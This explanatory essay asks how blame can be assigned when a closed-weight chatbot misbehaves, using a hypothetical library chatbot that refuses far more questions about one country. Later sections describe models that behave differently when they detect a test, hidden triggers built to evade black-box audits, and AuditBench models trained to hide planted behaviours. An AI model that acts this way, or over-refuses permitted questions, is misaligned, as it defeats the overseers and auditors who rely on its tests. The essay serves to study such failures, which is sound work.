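# Who is at fault when a closed language model misbehaves: what can be established without access to its internals

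## From bad behaviour to blame: the parties, the components and the levels of access

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Other software picks tokens from those probabilities until an answer is complete. Many of the most widely used models, including OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are closed-weight, which means that the vendor, the company that develops and sells the model, keeps its parameters private. Everyone else can use the model only through the vendor's service or through a host, a company that serves models made by others. A deployer is a business or public body that builds a product on the model. When the product misbehaves, users and outside researchers see only the text that went in and the text that came out. They can often show that something is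 wrong, but fault depends on the cause, which is much harder for them to determine.

In a hypothetical case, a public library offers its readers a chatbot that runs on a closed-weight model. A librarian asks it a hundred questions about elections in country A, then the same hundred about country B, changing only the names. The chatbot declines forty of the questions about A and three of those about B. The librarian has carried out a behavioural audit, a test that uses only inputs and outputs. The audit tested the whole deployed system, meaning the model and everything around it, and almost any part of that system could have produced the difference.

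- The vendor may have trained the model on examples, or on the verdicts of human raters, that rewarded caution about A. The refusals then come from the parameters themselves, and only the vendor can change those.
- A system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the user's message and that the user often cannot see, may tell the model to avoid A's politics. The vendor can write one and the library can add its own.
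- A filter, a separate program that blocks certain inputs or outputs, may react to the name of a party or a militia in A. The vendor, the host or the library could have installed it.
- The vendor may run a router, which sends questions that look sensitive to a different and more cautious model.
- A bug in the serving software may spoil answers that contain A's alphabet. Whoever runs the servers, vendor or host, controls that code.
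- The library may have told the chatbot to answer only from its own catalogue, which holds little on A.
- The software picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can get an answer on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Nobody controls a single draw, though somebody set the temperature, the setting that governs how random the picks are.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds web search, customisation to the individual user and hidden reasoning steps to the components that a commercial chatbot may contain.

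Chance is the easiest explanation to test. If 43 refusals fell at random among 200 questions, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 3 would occur less than once in a billion tries. In a smaller test, with ten questions on each country and four refusals in total, random refusals would all fall on the same country about nine times in a hundred. The librarian can therefore rule out chance by asking enough questions, provided they are not near-copies of one another. The other explanations would remain, because each of them fits the 40-to-3 split.

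### Cause, fault and the duty to answer

Complaints about a chatbot tend to confuse causal attribution, culpability and accountability. Causal attribution means identifying the component or decision that produced the behaviour. A party is culpable if it caused or allowed the behaviour, could have prevented it, and knew or should have known of the risk. Accountability is a duty to explain, correct or compensate, and a party can have this duty without proof of fault.

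*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes its account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a person is to blame for a harm when her faulty action caused it. Its view of accountability comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify itself, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and sanctions may follow. Anyone who sets up such a relation has to decide who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The party that answers need not be the one that caused the harm. It may be answerable because it has the money to pay, can explain what happened or holds a senior position.

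The library owes its readers an answer because it offered them the chatbot, even if the refusals began in a training run it knew nothing about. If the vendor traces the refusals to a bug that no sensible test would have caught, the refusals have a cause and someone has a duty to repair the problem, but nobody is at fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out two conditions that philosophers usually attach to blame: the person had enough control over the action, and she was sufficiently aware of what she was doing and what might follow. (The law has its own tests of fault.) In the entry's running example, John presses a wall button at the fitness centre where he works, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. Ignorance can excuse, but most philosophers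 hold that it does not fully excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant, as John is because he threw away the operating booklet unread.

A vendor that never compared refusal rates across countries is in much the same position as John with his booklet. But Michael Zimmerman and others make a serious case that, because nobody can choose what to believe, people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier act or omission that they knew at the time was wrong. On this view, a vendor that never thought of running the comparison may well be excused. Opponents reply that people could then escape blame simply by not thinking about what they do. This reply seems stronger for a company than for a forgetful individual, since a company can assign someone to check.

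Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some require the person to have foreseen the specific kind of event that occurred, in this case a run of refusals about country A. Others think a more general belief is enough, and a vendor that trains a model to refuse almost certainly knows that it will sometimes refuse too much.

When a model's weights are closed, the parties differ in how much they control and know. The library's readers and outside researchers have neither control nor knowledge. The library controls its own prompt and catalogue but sees nothing of the vendor's side. The vendor can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or withdraw it from sale, but may not know the mechanism behind a given refusal, because having the weights does not mean being able to interpret them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues,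 2024) cites thorough accounts of how networks perform simple tasks, but describes extending such analysis to larger scales as an open challenge.

But a party can be at fault without understanding the mechanism. To be at fault for Mary's arm, John would have to know, or be in a position to know, that the button starts the treadmill, but not how the motor works. Similarly, a vendor whose own tests had shown the forty and the three would know enough to be at fault for doing nothing about them, whatever happened inside the network. An outsider therefore has to establish what the vendor tested, what complaints it received and what it did about them, and can't do so by questioning the chatbot.

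### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Some philosophers doubt that there is always somebody to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) notes that an ordinary machine's manual specifies what it will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so no manual can specify what it will do next. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Since responsibility requires control, and control requires knowledge, Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, and that society must either give up such machines or accept the responsibility gap.

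Unlike the lift, which kept learning after its sale, a snapshot of a language model (one fixed version of it) keeps the parameters it had when training ended, so the vendor can test exactly what it sells. The argument for language models therefore has to rest on other grounds, chiefly that nobody can try every input and that a neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, not in a list that anyone can read. Matthias makes this last point himself. These grounds support a narrower responsibility gap. They excuse a vendor for an occasional refusal that no reasonable test would have found, but hardly for a pattern that a librarian found in an afternoon.

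It is hard to assign responsibility when several parties contributed to a result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this problem of "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. The other three are that developers can dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", people can blame the computer as though it were a moral agent, and firms can own software while disclaiming liability for it in their terms of service. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate all four for machine learning.

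The standard illustration of many hands is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might not have been fatal without the others. Many of those involved could have acted differently, and the entry does not conclude that nobody was responsible, but it is hard to work out which of them should answer for the harm.

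A chatbot has other components besides its language model, and the components can alter one another's inputs and outputs. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls this a cascade. In its example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that he is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined messages as a crisis, the company's server passes on a crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply to match. The employee's remark ends up as a high-priority case with a formal report on file. Each component may have done roughly what its maker intended, so a search for the faulty one could find nothing.

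Neumann and Singh describe a second cascade, made up of stakeholders. The vendor, the application developer and the user each control some of the components and generally see only their own, so typically no one can observe the whole chain. An audit of the finished application may detect that something happened without showing how the parts combined to produce it. Opening the model's weights would not be enough to solve this, because the software around an open model can stay closed.

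*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides Matthias's problem into four gaps. A culpability gap exists when something has gone wrong and nobody can legitimately be blamed. An accountability gap exists when people cannot get, or cannot give, an explanation. It can be moral, between persons, or public, between citizens and public bodies. (The fourth gap concerns engineers and others who do not see preventing harm as their job.) A public library has a public accountability gap when its reader asks why the chatbot will not discuss A's elections and the librarian cannot tell her, because the vendor has told the library nothing. The paper cites a harsher case from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which private contractors could not or would not disclose why the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits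 had failed.

The distinction matters for closed models because the two gaps have different sources. A culpability gap comes at least partly from the technology, which is hard to predict. Much of the accountability gap comes from a business decision, so a vendor could narrow it without any scientific advance. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, developers withhold data and engineering details to guard against industrial espionage and to keep customers tied to them.

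Critics think that talk of responsibility gaps is overblown, since people chose to build, sell and install the system. Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, and that a society that adopts an error-prone diagnostic machine has decided to accept the risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such systems with bridges. People accept that a bridge sometimes collapses with nobody culpable, as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk of failure as low as was feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge and nobody has settled what it means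 for AI. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) makes a different criticism, that the supposedly new gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the old question of whether a collective can itself be responsible.

The critics have the stronger case that someone is to blame, at least for closed-weight models, because releasing a model, testing it and keeping records are ordinary decisions by people who could have decided otherwise. But the librarian can conclude from this only that somebody probably made a poor choice, not whether it was the vendor, the host or the library.

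### What each kind of access can show

Identifying who is at fault depends on what the investigator is allowed to see. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The questions in the table apply their scheme to the library's chatbot.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Questions it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send queries and read the answers | Does the chatbot refuse more often about A? Which wordings set it off? |
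| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or some neuron activations | How close was the model to answering? Does the name of A alone shift the odds of a refusal? |
| White-box | Full access to weights and internal activations, including the ability to fine-tune (train further) | Which internal features drive the refusals? Does a little more training bring out the withheld answer? |
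| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Which dataset, instruction or code change lies behind the refusals? Who decided on it, and what had the vendor's tests shown? |

Black-box access makes it hard to assign blame because an auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately. Casper and colleagues give input and output filters as their example. A refusal from a filter can have the same wording as one from the model. Asking the chatbot why it declined does not help much, since the explanations language models give for their decisions tend not to reflect how those decisions were actually produced.

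White-box access lets an auditor draw evidence from a model's internal state as well as its answers. Suppose she suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. If she can only query the model and finds no pandering, she has shown only that her queries did not bring it out. With access to the activations, she can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether a user has said he is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two differently. Casper and colleagues use this example to illustrate what white-box methods could offer, and they call the methods imperfect.

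For culpability, outside-the-box access matters most. An auditor with only the weights might discover that a certain internal feature triggers the refusals and still have no idea whether anyone at the vendor knew. Training details can help trace a problem to a deliberate choice, and internal evaluation reports give some insight into how the developer responded to what it found. The knowledge condition depends on those facts. The usual objection to such access is the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues respond with arrangements that keep the weights on the vendor's servers. Under one of these, which they call de facto white-box access, auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its parameters. They acknowledge that building an interface flexible and secure enough for this is an unsolved research problem.

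### What a closed model does to inference

Most outsiders have little more than black-box access. Michaelov and colleagues ask which conclusions a scientist can safely draw from such access, and they find three problems. They write about research practice, but the same problems hinder anyone trying to assign blame.

They call one the versioning problem. Anyone who draws a conclusion about a model assumes that the version tested is the one that will answer tomorrow, but vendors change their products, sometimes without announcement. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can tell if a number is prime, on which the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Vendors also retire models. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can now repeat the test on them. Even a fixed version can behave differently on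 other hardware or after quantization (storing the parameters at lower precision to save computing), and vendors rarely disclose such details. If the librarian's complaint takes two months to reach the vendor, the system that refused may no longer exist.

Like the librarian, a scientist studying a closed system faces a list of possible causes for its behaviour: the language model and anything around it. This is called the credit assignment problem. For example, a system with a calculator attached does better at arithmetic than the bare model inside it, but someone who sees only the answers could credit the model with the calculator's work. Hidden system prompts make the problem worse, because language models are extremely sensitive to small changes in their instructions. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way round the problem while the model stays embedded in a closed product. A vendor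 could solve it by offering the bare model, as OpenAI once did with the original GPT-3.

The information restriction problem is that text is a poor record of what a model computed. Michaelov and colleagues imagine a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers would learn something from whether a model gives "leaves", which is unlikely but possible, a higher probability than "water", which is impossible, but the single most likely word doesn't show this. Some services report log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a possible next token), but usually only for the few most likely tokens. Asking the model to state its probabilities in words doesn't solve the problem, because the stated figures may not match the computed ones.

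Some inferences are still valid despite these problems. If a closed system did something once, that proves a system can do it, whatever was inside. A one-off solution, such as a mathematical proof, also stands if people can check it for themselves. Evaluating a closed model, comparing it with another, or explaining its behaviour from its outputs is possible "only in principle", if someone first deals with the problems that apply. Michaelov and colleagues supply a reporting checklist for researchers who try. They rule out mechanistic explanation of a closed model, which would require an account of the internal computation that produced a behaviour. Even open weights allow such an explanation only sometimes, because the answer may lie in the training data.

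By this standard, the librarian has an existence proof that a certain product refused forty questions about A and three about B on certain dates. That is useful, and Michaelov and colleagues say that an existence proof of harmful behaviour can have immediate real-world consequences. If the vendor also guaranteed a stable version, the librarian could evaluate the product as a whole and expect the result to hold, but still wouldn't know why the product behaved that way.

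Assigning blame may take less evidence than a scientific explanation does, however. A scientist who studies language models has to separate the model from the filter, but a reader with a complaint doesn't need to if the same company runs both. Suppose the library removes its own prompt and catalogue restriction, buys directly from the vendor with no host in between, and still gets forty refusals against three. The library still doesn't know which component is responsible, but all the remaining components belong to the vendor. The inference is weaker if the library's and the vendor's instructions together caused the original refusals, because removing the library's instructions would then change the numbers without clearing the vendor.

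## What inputs and outputs can prove: the theoretical limits

The librarian has 200 answers and could collect 20,000. Even that many can reveal the cause of the refusals only if the cause is identifiable, meaning that the available data could, in principle, single out one explanation.

If someone knows only that two parcels weigh ten kilograms together, the weight of each is not identifiable. A more exact scale doesn't help, because parcels of four and six kilograms have the same total as parcels of three and seven. Weighing one parcel by itself is enough to determine both weights.

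Suppose an auditor wants to find the cause of a chatbot's behaviour. Each candidate cause implies a probability for every record of questions and answers the auditor could collect. Two causes are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability for every such record, and the cause is identifiable only if no two candidates are equivalent. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists unidentifiability among the limits on what anyone can learn about a black-box system. It points out that no amount of data helps when different causes map to the same output, because the mapping loses the information that would distinguish them.

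Asking more questions can rule out chance, but it cannot distinguish a trained habit of refusing from a filter if both would produce the same refusals equally often. This limit depends on what the auditor is allowed to observe. Someone who can open the filter's log may be able to tell the two causes apart even when the answers look the same.

### Behaviour inside and outside a test

People who test language models for safety also worry that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks when a test can verify that a model is aligned, meaning that it keeps to its intended norms in every situation, including those the testers didn't try. He calls a finite test protocol an evaluation regime; examples are a published benchmark and the librarian's list of 200 questions. A hypothesis specifies how the model would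 behave in every possible conversation. All the hypotheses that imply the same probabilities for the test's results form an indistinguishability set. Passing the test shows only that the model belongs to this set. If the hypotheses in the set differ on whether the model is aligned, he calls this normative indistinguishability.

His theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The tester sees the model in a finite set of conversations, which leaves out many possible ones.
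- The model's behaviour may depend on signs that correlate with being in a test. Santos-Grueiro calls this evaluation awareness, but it requires no awareness in the ordinary sense. A habit of answering differently when prompts have a certain format would be enough.
- At least two hypotheses agree in every conversation that the test covers and disagree in some that it doesn't.

Nobody can therefore use behaviour in the test to tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a given test conversation is the product of the tester's probabilities of asking each question and the model's probabilities of giving each reply, averaged over the signs the model might pick up. The tester's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, and the model's are the same by assumption. Each possible test result therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, even if the test is repeated.

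The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption that such a pair of hypotheses exists, so it matters only if real systems can come in such pairs. Santos-Grueiro simulates two agents crossing a grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge, which always has guardrails in the tests. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in the test setting, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In simulated use, where the guardrails were missing half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48%.

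Santos-Grueiro also produced a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, that followed one policy on every unseen prompt when a standard notice labeled it a test, and a different policy when the notice labeled it ordinary use. With reworded notices, the model chose the intended policy in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. So a language model can pass a test perfectly and behave differently outside it. But he made this model deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often a vendor's ordinary training produces one. Because the model did poorly with reworded notices, the result also suggests that an auditor who varies how her tests look has some chance of exposing a model like this.

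Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem conditional, not a universal impossibility result. Identifiability could return, for instance, if models were too simple to respond to context. He does not claim that behavioural tests are useless, or that a model that behaves well is probably deceiving anyone. In his view, a benchmark is a valid measure of performance under the conditions it tests, but it is a mistake to extend the result to situations it never covered.

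He also derives a bound that auditors can use. A model can treat tests and real use differently only to the extent that its inputs differ between them. If the two are equally common, and the inputs carry I nats of information about which one the model is in, the probability of any type of reply can differ between them by at most √(2I). Inputs that fully revealed which one it was would carry about 0.69 nats. At 0.02 nats, the largest possible difference is 20 percentage points. An auditor can therefore reduce the possible difference in behavior by making her questions look like those of ordinary readers.

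For someone assigning blame, the theorem is mainly a reason to distrust tests that find no misbehavior. The vendor may tell the librarian that its own tests found equal refusal rates for both countries. This could be true even of a model that refuses readers' questions about A, if the vendor's test prompts were unlike anything readers type. Evidence of misbehavior does not have this weakness, because the forty refusals happened whatever the model would do on other prompts.

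### Two worlds, one record

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) expresses the problem as an error rate. It studies the decision whether to approve an update to an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text. In one example, a hospital tests a rule that gives on-call clinicians a temporary token for exporting records. The audit contains the same requests and no violations in two possible worlds. In the safe world, every token expires before the next shift. In the harmful world, another program keeps some tokens alive, and a later change sends the records of a rare group of patients through those sessions. The hospital should approve the rule in the safe world and hold it back in the harmful one, but nothing in the audit shows which world it is in.

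Any rule that decides from the audit alone has the same chance of each decision in both worlds, because the audit is the same in both. The rule approves with probability p, holds back with probability q and abstains with probability r, so p + q = 1 − r. Approving is a mistake in the harmful world and holding back is a mistake in the safe one, so the error rates in those worlds are p and q respectively. The larger of p and q is at least their average, so the error rate is at least (1 − r)/2 in at least one of the worlds. Behera and Payal present this as an application of standard arguments and claim no new principle.

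Their theorem is about approving software, and the following adaptation to blame, with its invented numbers, is not theirs. Suppose the library buys its chatbot through a host, and consider two worlds:

- In the training world, the vendor trained the model to refuse questions about country A's politics, and the host does not filter them.
- In the filter world, the model would answer, but a filter that the host installed blocks the questions and returns a refusal in the model's usual words.

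For every question the librarian can ask, the chance of each possible reply is the same in both worlds. Suppose also that whoever caused the refusals knew about them and could have prevented them. Then the vendor is at fault in the training world and the host in the filter world. The table shows how often different ways of reaching a verdict would blame the wrong party.

| Rule for reaching a verdict | Error rate in the training world | Error rate in the filter world |
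|---|---|---|
| Always blame the vendor | 0% | 100% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Abstain 20% of the time, otherwise toss a coin | 40% | 40% |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% |

Without abstention, no rule can bring the error rate below 50% in both worlds. With 20% abstention, the limit falls to 40%, but only because the rule gives fewer verdicts. Out of every hundred cases, it decides eighty and gets forty wrong, so a verdict is still no more reliable than a coin toss.

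### Evidence that leaves suspicion where it was

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, leads to the same place. In terms of odds it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. For the training world and the filter world, these probabilities are equal whatever the librarian records, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses this step in a proof about models with a hidden trigger, a kind of input that sets off unsafe behaviour. If an evaluator starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and all their queries miss the trigger, they should still think so after the last query.

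This is easy to overlook, because an audit can increase suspicion of one party without providing any evidence against that party in particular. Suppose the librarian begins by giving the vendor's training a probability of 42%, the host's filter 18% and chance 40%. The split of 40 refusals to 3 all but eliminates chance, and the other two probabilities rise to 70% and 30%. She might well cite the audit as her reason for blaming the vendor, but it has left the odds between vendor and host at seven to three. A colleague who began with 18% for training and 42% for the filter could study the same 200 answers and end up 70% sure that the host was to blame.

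The librarian may have had good reasons for her initial suspicion, such as similar complaints about the vendor's other products. If so, she should cite those complaints as support for her accusation instead of the audit.

To do better, she needs an observation that is more likely in one world than in the other. Suppose the host agrees to switch off its filter. With the filter on, the chatbot refused a typical question about A's politics 90% of the time in both worlds. With it off, the chatbot would still refuse 90% of the time in the training world, but only 5% of the time in the filter world, since even a model not trained to refuse such questions occasionally does. The librarian asks one question and gets an answer, which was 95% likely in the filter world and 10% likely in the training world, a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of the filter. Her probability that the filter was responsible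 rises from 30% to 80%, and a second, independent answer would raise it to 97%. Her colleague, who was at 70%, goes to 96% after the first answer, so the two now broadly agree. If the chatbot had refused instead, the librarian's probability that training was responsible would have risen from 70% to 98%.

Srivastava gives a general formula for the error rate when evidence separates two worlds imperfectly. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two worlds. The distance is 0 when the records are identical and 1 when a record always shows which world it came from. If the two worlds are equally likely beforehand, even the best rule errs with probability (1 − distance)/2. At a distance of 0, the error rate is 50%, as in Behera and Payal. Asking one question with the filter off gives a distance of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the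 error rate falls to 7.5%.

The calculation with the filter off has three weaknesses. It considers only two worlds, but a hidden instruction from the vendor would also remain after the host's filter was removed. A refusal would then clear the filter without showing that training was responsible, which is the credit assignment problem again. If the model and the filter would each have refused on their own, the refusals would continue and the host would look innocent, even though its filter had also blocked the topic. The librarian also has to take the host's word that the filter is off, and the host has an interest in the outcome.

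### How far the argument reaches

The two-world bound applies only if the records are identical and the verdicts are opposed. The verdicts are not opposed if one company runs both the model and the filter. In any real case, it is also uncertain whether the records are identical, because two causes that produce the same answers to 200 questions may well produce different answers to the 201st.

Sometimes the difference is merely rare. If two systems reply differently to one question in a thousand, then by Srivastava's calculation it takes 2,996 randomly drawn questions to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one, which is few enough to ask with a short program. An auditor who can guess the pattern needs far fewer. For example, an auditor could detect a filter that reacts to the name of a militia by asking the same question with and without the name. Srivastava also proves that skill in choosing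 questions does not help against a trigger scattered at random over all possible inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trigger can even be impossible to find by any practical search without its secret key. A careless fault may thus be easier to find from outside than a deliberately hidden one, even though the deliberate one deserves more blame.

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) includes a proof that deliberately changing a model's inputs can reveal more than observing it on ordinary data. It considers two hypothetical models that read charts of market prices. One responds to the feature that counts as evidence, and the other responds to a trend that nearly always accompanies it. On ordinary market data, the models differ only in the rare cases where one feature appears without the other. An experimenter can tell the models apart by changing one feature and holding the other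 fixed. The librarian can do the equivalent by writing questions that separate features that usually occur together, such as A's politics and the names that might trigger a filter.

Some causes can be detected from a model's outputs. *Forty Questions* (2026) presents a method for identifying a language model from its one-word answers. A test like this might reveal that a host had quietly replaced the vendor's model with another, and it would need only ordinary access. *KBF* (2026) audits services by comparing their answers to harmless factual questions with those of a reference service. When its test rejects a service, the paper claims only that the service was inconsistent with the reference under the test conditions. This rules out that both services run the same system in the same way, but does not show whether the host changed the model, the instructions or something else.

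Access to a little more than the text can also help. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) proves another two-world result, using a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded. In one world the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In the other it does not, and an honest model declines to answer. A model given only the question must produce the same mix of replies in both worlds. It cannot both report the conclusion more than half the time and decline more than half the time, so it fails in at least one world.

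They propose that vendors release numbers from the computation along with the text, including log-probabilities and entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. They score each signal by how often it would rank a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. In their tests, entropy scored 0.757, a modest gain over combinations of text features, which never exceeded 0.70. The models' own statements of confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, worse than guessing, because the models expressed the most confidence in fabricated answers. Such numbers can help only where the computation differs between the worlds. In the librarian's case, the numbers would differ if the service reported them from before any filter acted, since the model would assign more probability to a refusal in the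 training world and to an answer in the filter world.

Behera and Payal tested how many new observations are needed to tell their own matched worlds apart. Their monitor watches what happens after an update goes live and gives no verdict until the evidence is strong enough. They simulated 272 pairs of worlds, running each world twenty times. After 20,000 observations, the monitor had reached the correct verdict in at least sixteen of the twenty runs for every world. They then tried 18 settings with varying margins, some with rare groups or missing data, and only four met their standard within 20,000 observations. Even when the right kind of evidence makes it possible in theory to tell two worlds apart, there may be too little of it to do so in practice.

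White-box access may not end the uncertainty. Santos-Grueiro thinks internal evidence is the most natural way to shrink the set of indistinguishable hypotheses, but does not claim that it always would, or that present tools are good enough. It helps only if the hypotheses correspond to different internal computations and the auditor can read them reliably. In Srivastava's analysis, an auditor with a less reliable tool needs more samples. Suppose an auditor uses a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal state, to estimate how often a hidden trigger is active. The quality of the probe is its accuracy on inputs with the trigger plus its accuracy on inputs without it, minus one. A perfect probe has quality 1, and one that is right 60% of the time on each kind of input has quality 0.2. The variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the quality, so an auditor using the weaker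 probe may need about 25 times as many samples as one using a perfect probe to reach the same precision.

Several explanations can fit a network even when every part of it is visible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to report whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They searched exhaustively for circuits, parts of the network that do the whole job by themselves. They found 85 perfect ones, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, and the researchers had no agreed criterion for choosing between them. Somewhat larger networks had many more, although networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer. The researchers stress that these are toy networks and that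 large language models may differ, but they want anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why.

This ambiguity need not prevent us from assigning blame, because all of those explanations place the computation inside the network rather than in an outside program. An auditor with the weights of the chatbot's model could run it without the host's filter and see whether it refuses, even if she could never identify the circuit responsible. But if she suspects a hidden tendency inside the model, she does depend on interpreting its internals. In experiments such as AuditBench, researchers test how well auditors do this in practice by planting a known behaviour in a model and checking whether an auditor can find it.

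## Experiments in which the true fault is known

If the librarian blames the host's filter, she may never find out whether she was right. The same is true of most accusations against closed systems, so nobody knows how often they are correct. When researchers plant the fault themselves, they can check an investigator's verdict. They can also repeat the test with different tools or poorer records and see how much accuracy changes.

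Such a score covers only the question the investigator had to answer. Someone who can identify a model's bad behavior may still be unable to say which company introduced it, or whether that company did anything wrong.

### Finding a planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each test model one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include constantly flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The last resembles the bias the librarian suspects.

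All the main test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the models described their behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to disclose it. The milder method used only examples of discreet answers, while the stricter one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing disclosure gives 56 models.

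The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for 11,648 runs in all.

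Every set of tools included ordinary chat, and most of the black-box sets added one of three techniques. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion makes it continue raw text with no conversation around it. The agent could write the inputs for these itself, or it could use "scaffolded" versions, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent received all the results.

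| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion by hand | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
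| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

One of the 14 behaviours was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. With chat alone, the agent rarely found it because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, since its training had contained such users. The agent followed up on these messages and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

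The five white-box tools read or altered the model's activations. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against disclosure, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on KTO-trained models. Honesty steering, which pushes the activations towards those that accompany honest answers, did harm overall. It often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent spent time on false leads.

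The training method mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against disclosure, but only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. In this last group, which was the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An outsider doesn't know how a vendor trained its model, so she can't tell which of these rates is closer to her own chance of success.

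### Whether auditors need internal access

The three best tools did not use the models' weights, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The conflict is smaller than it looks, mainly because the agent only had to find out what a model did, not why.

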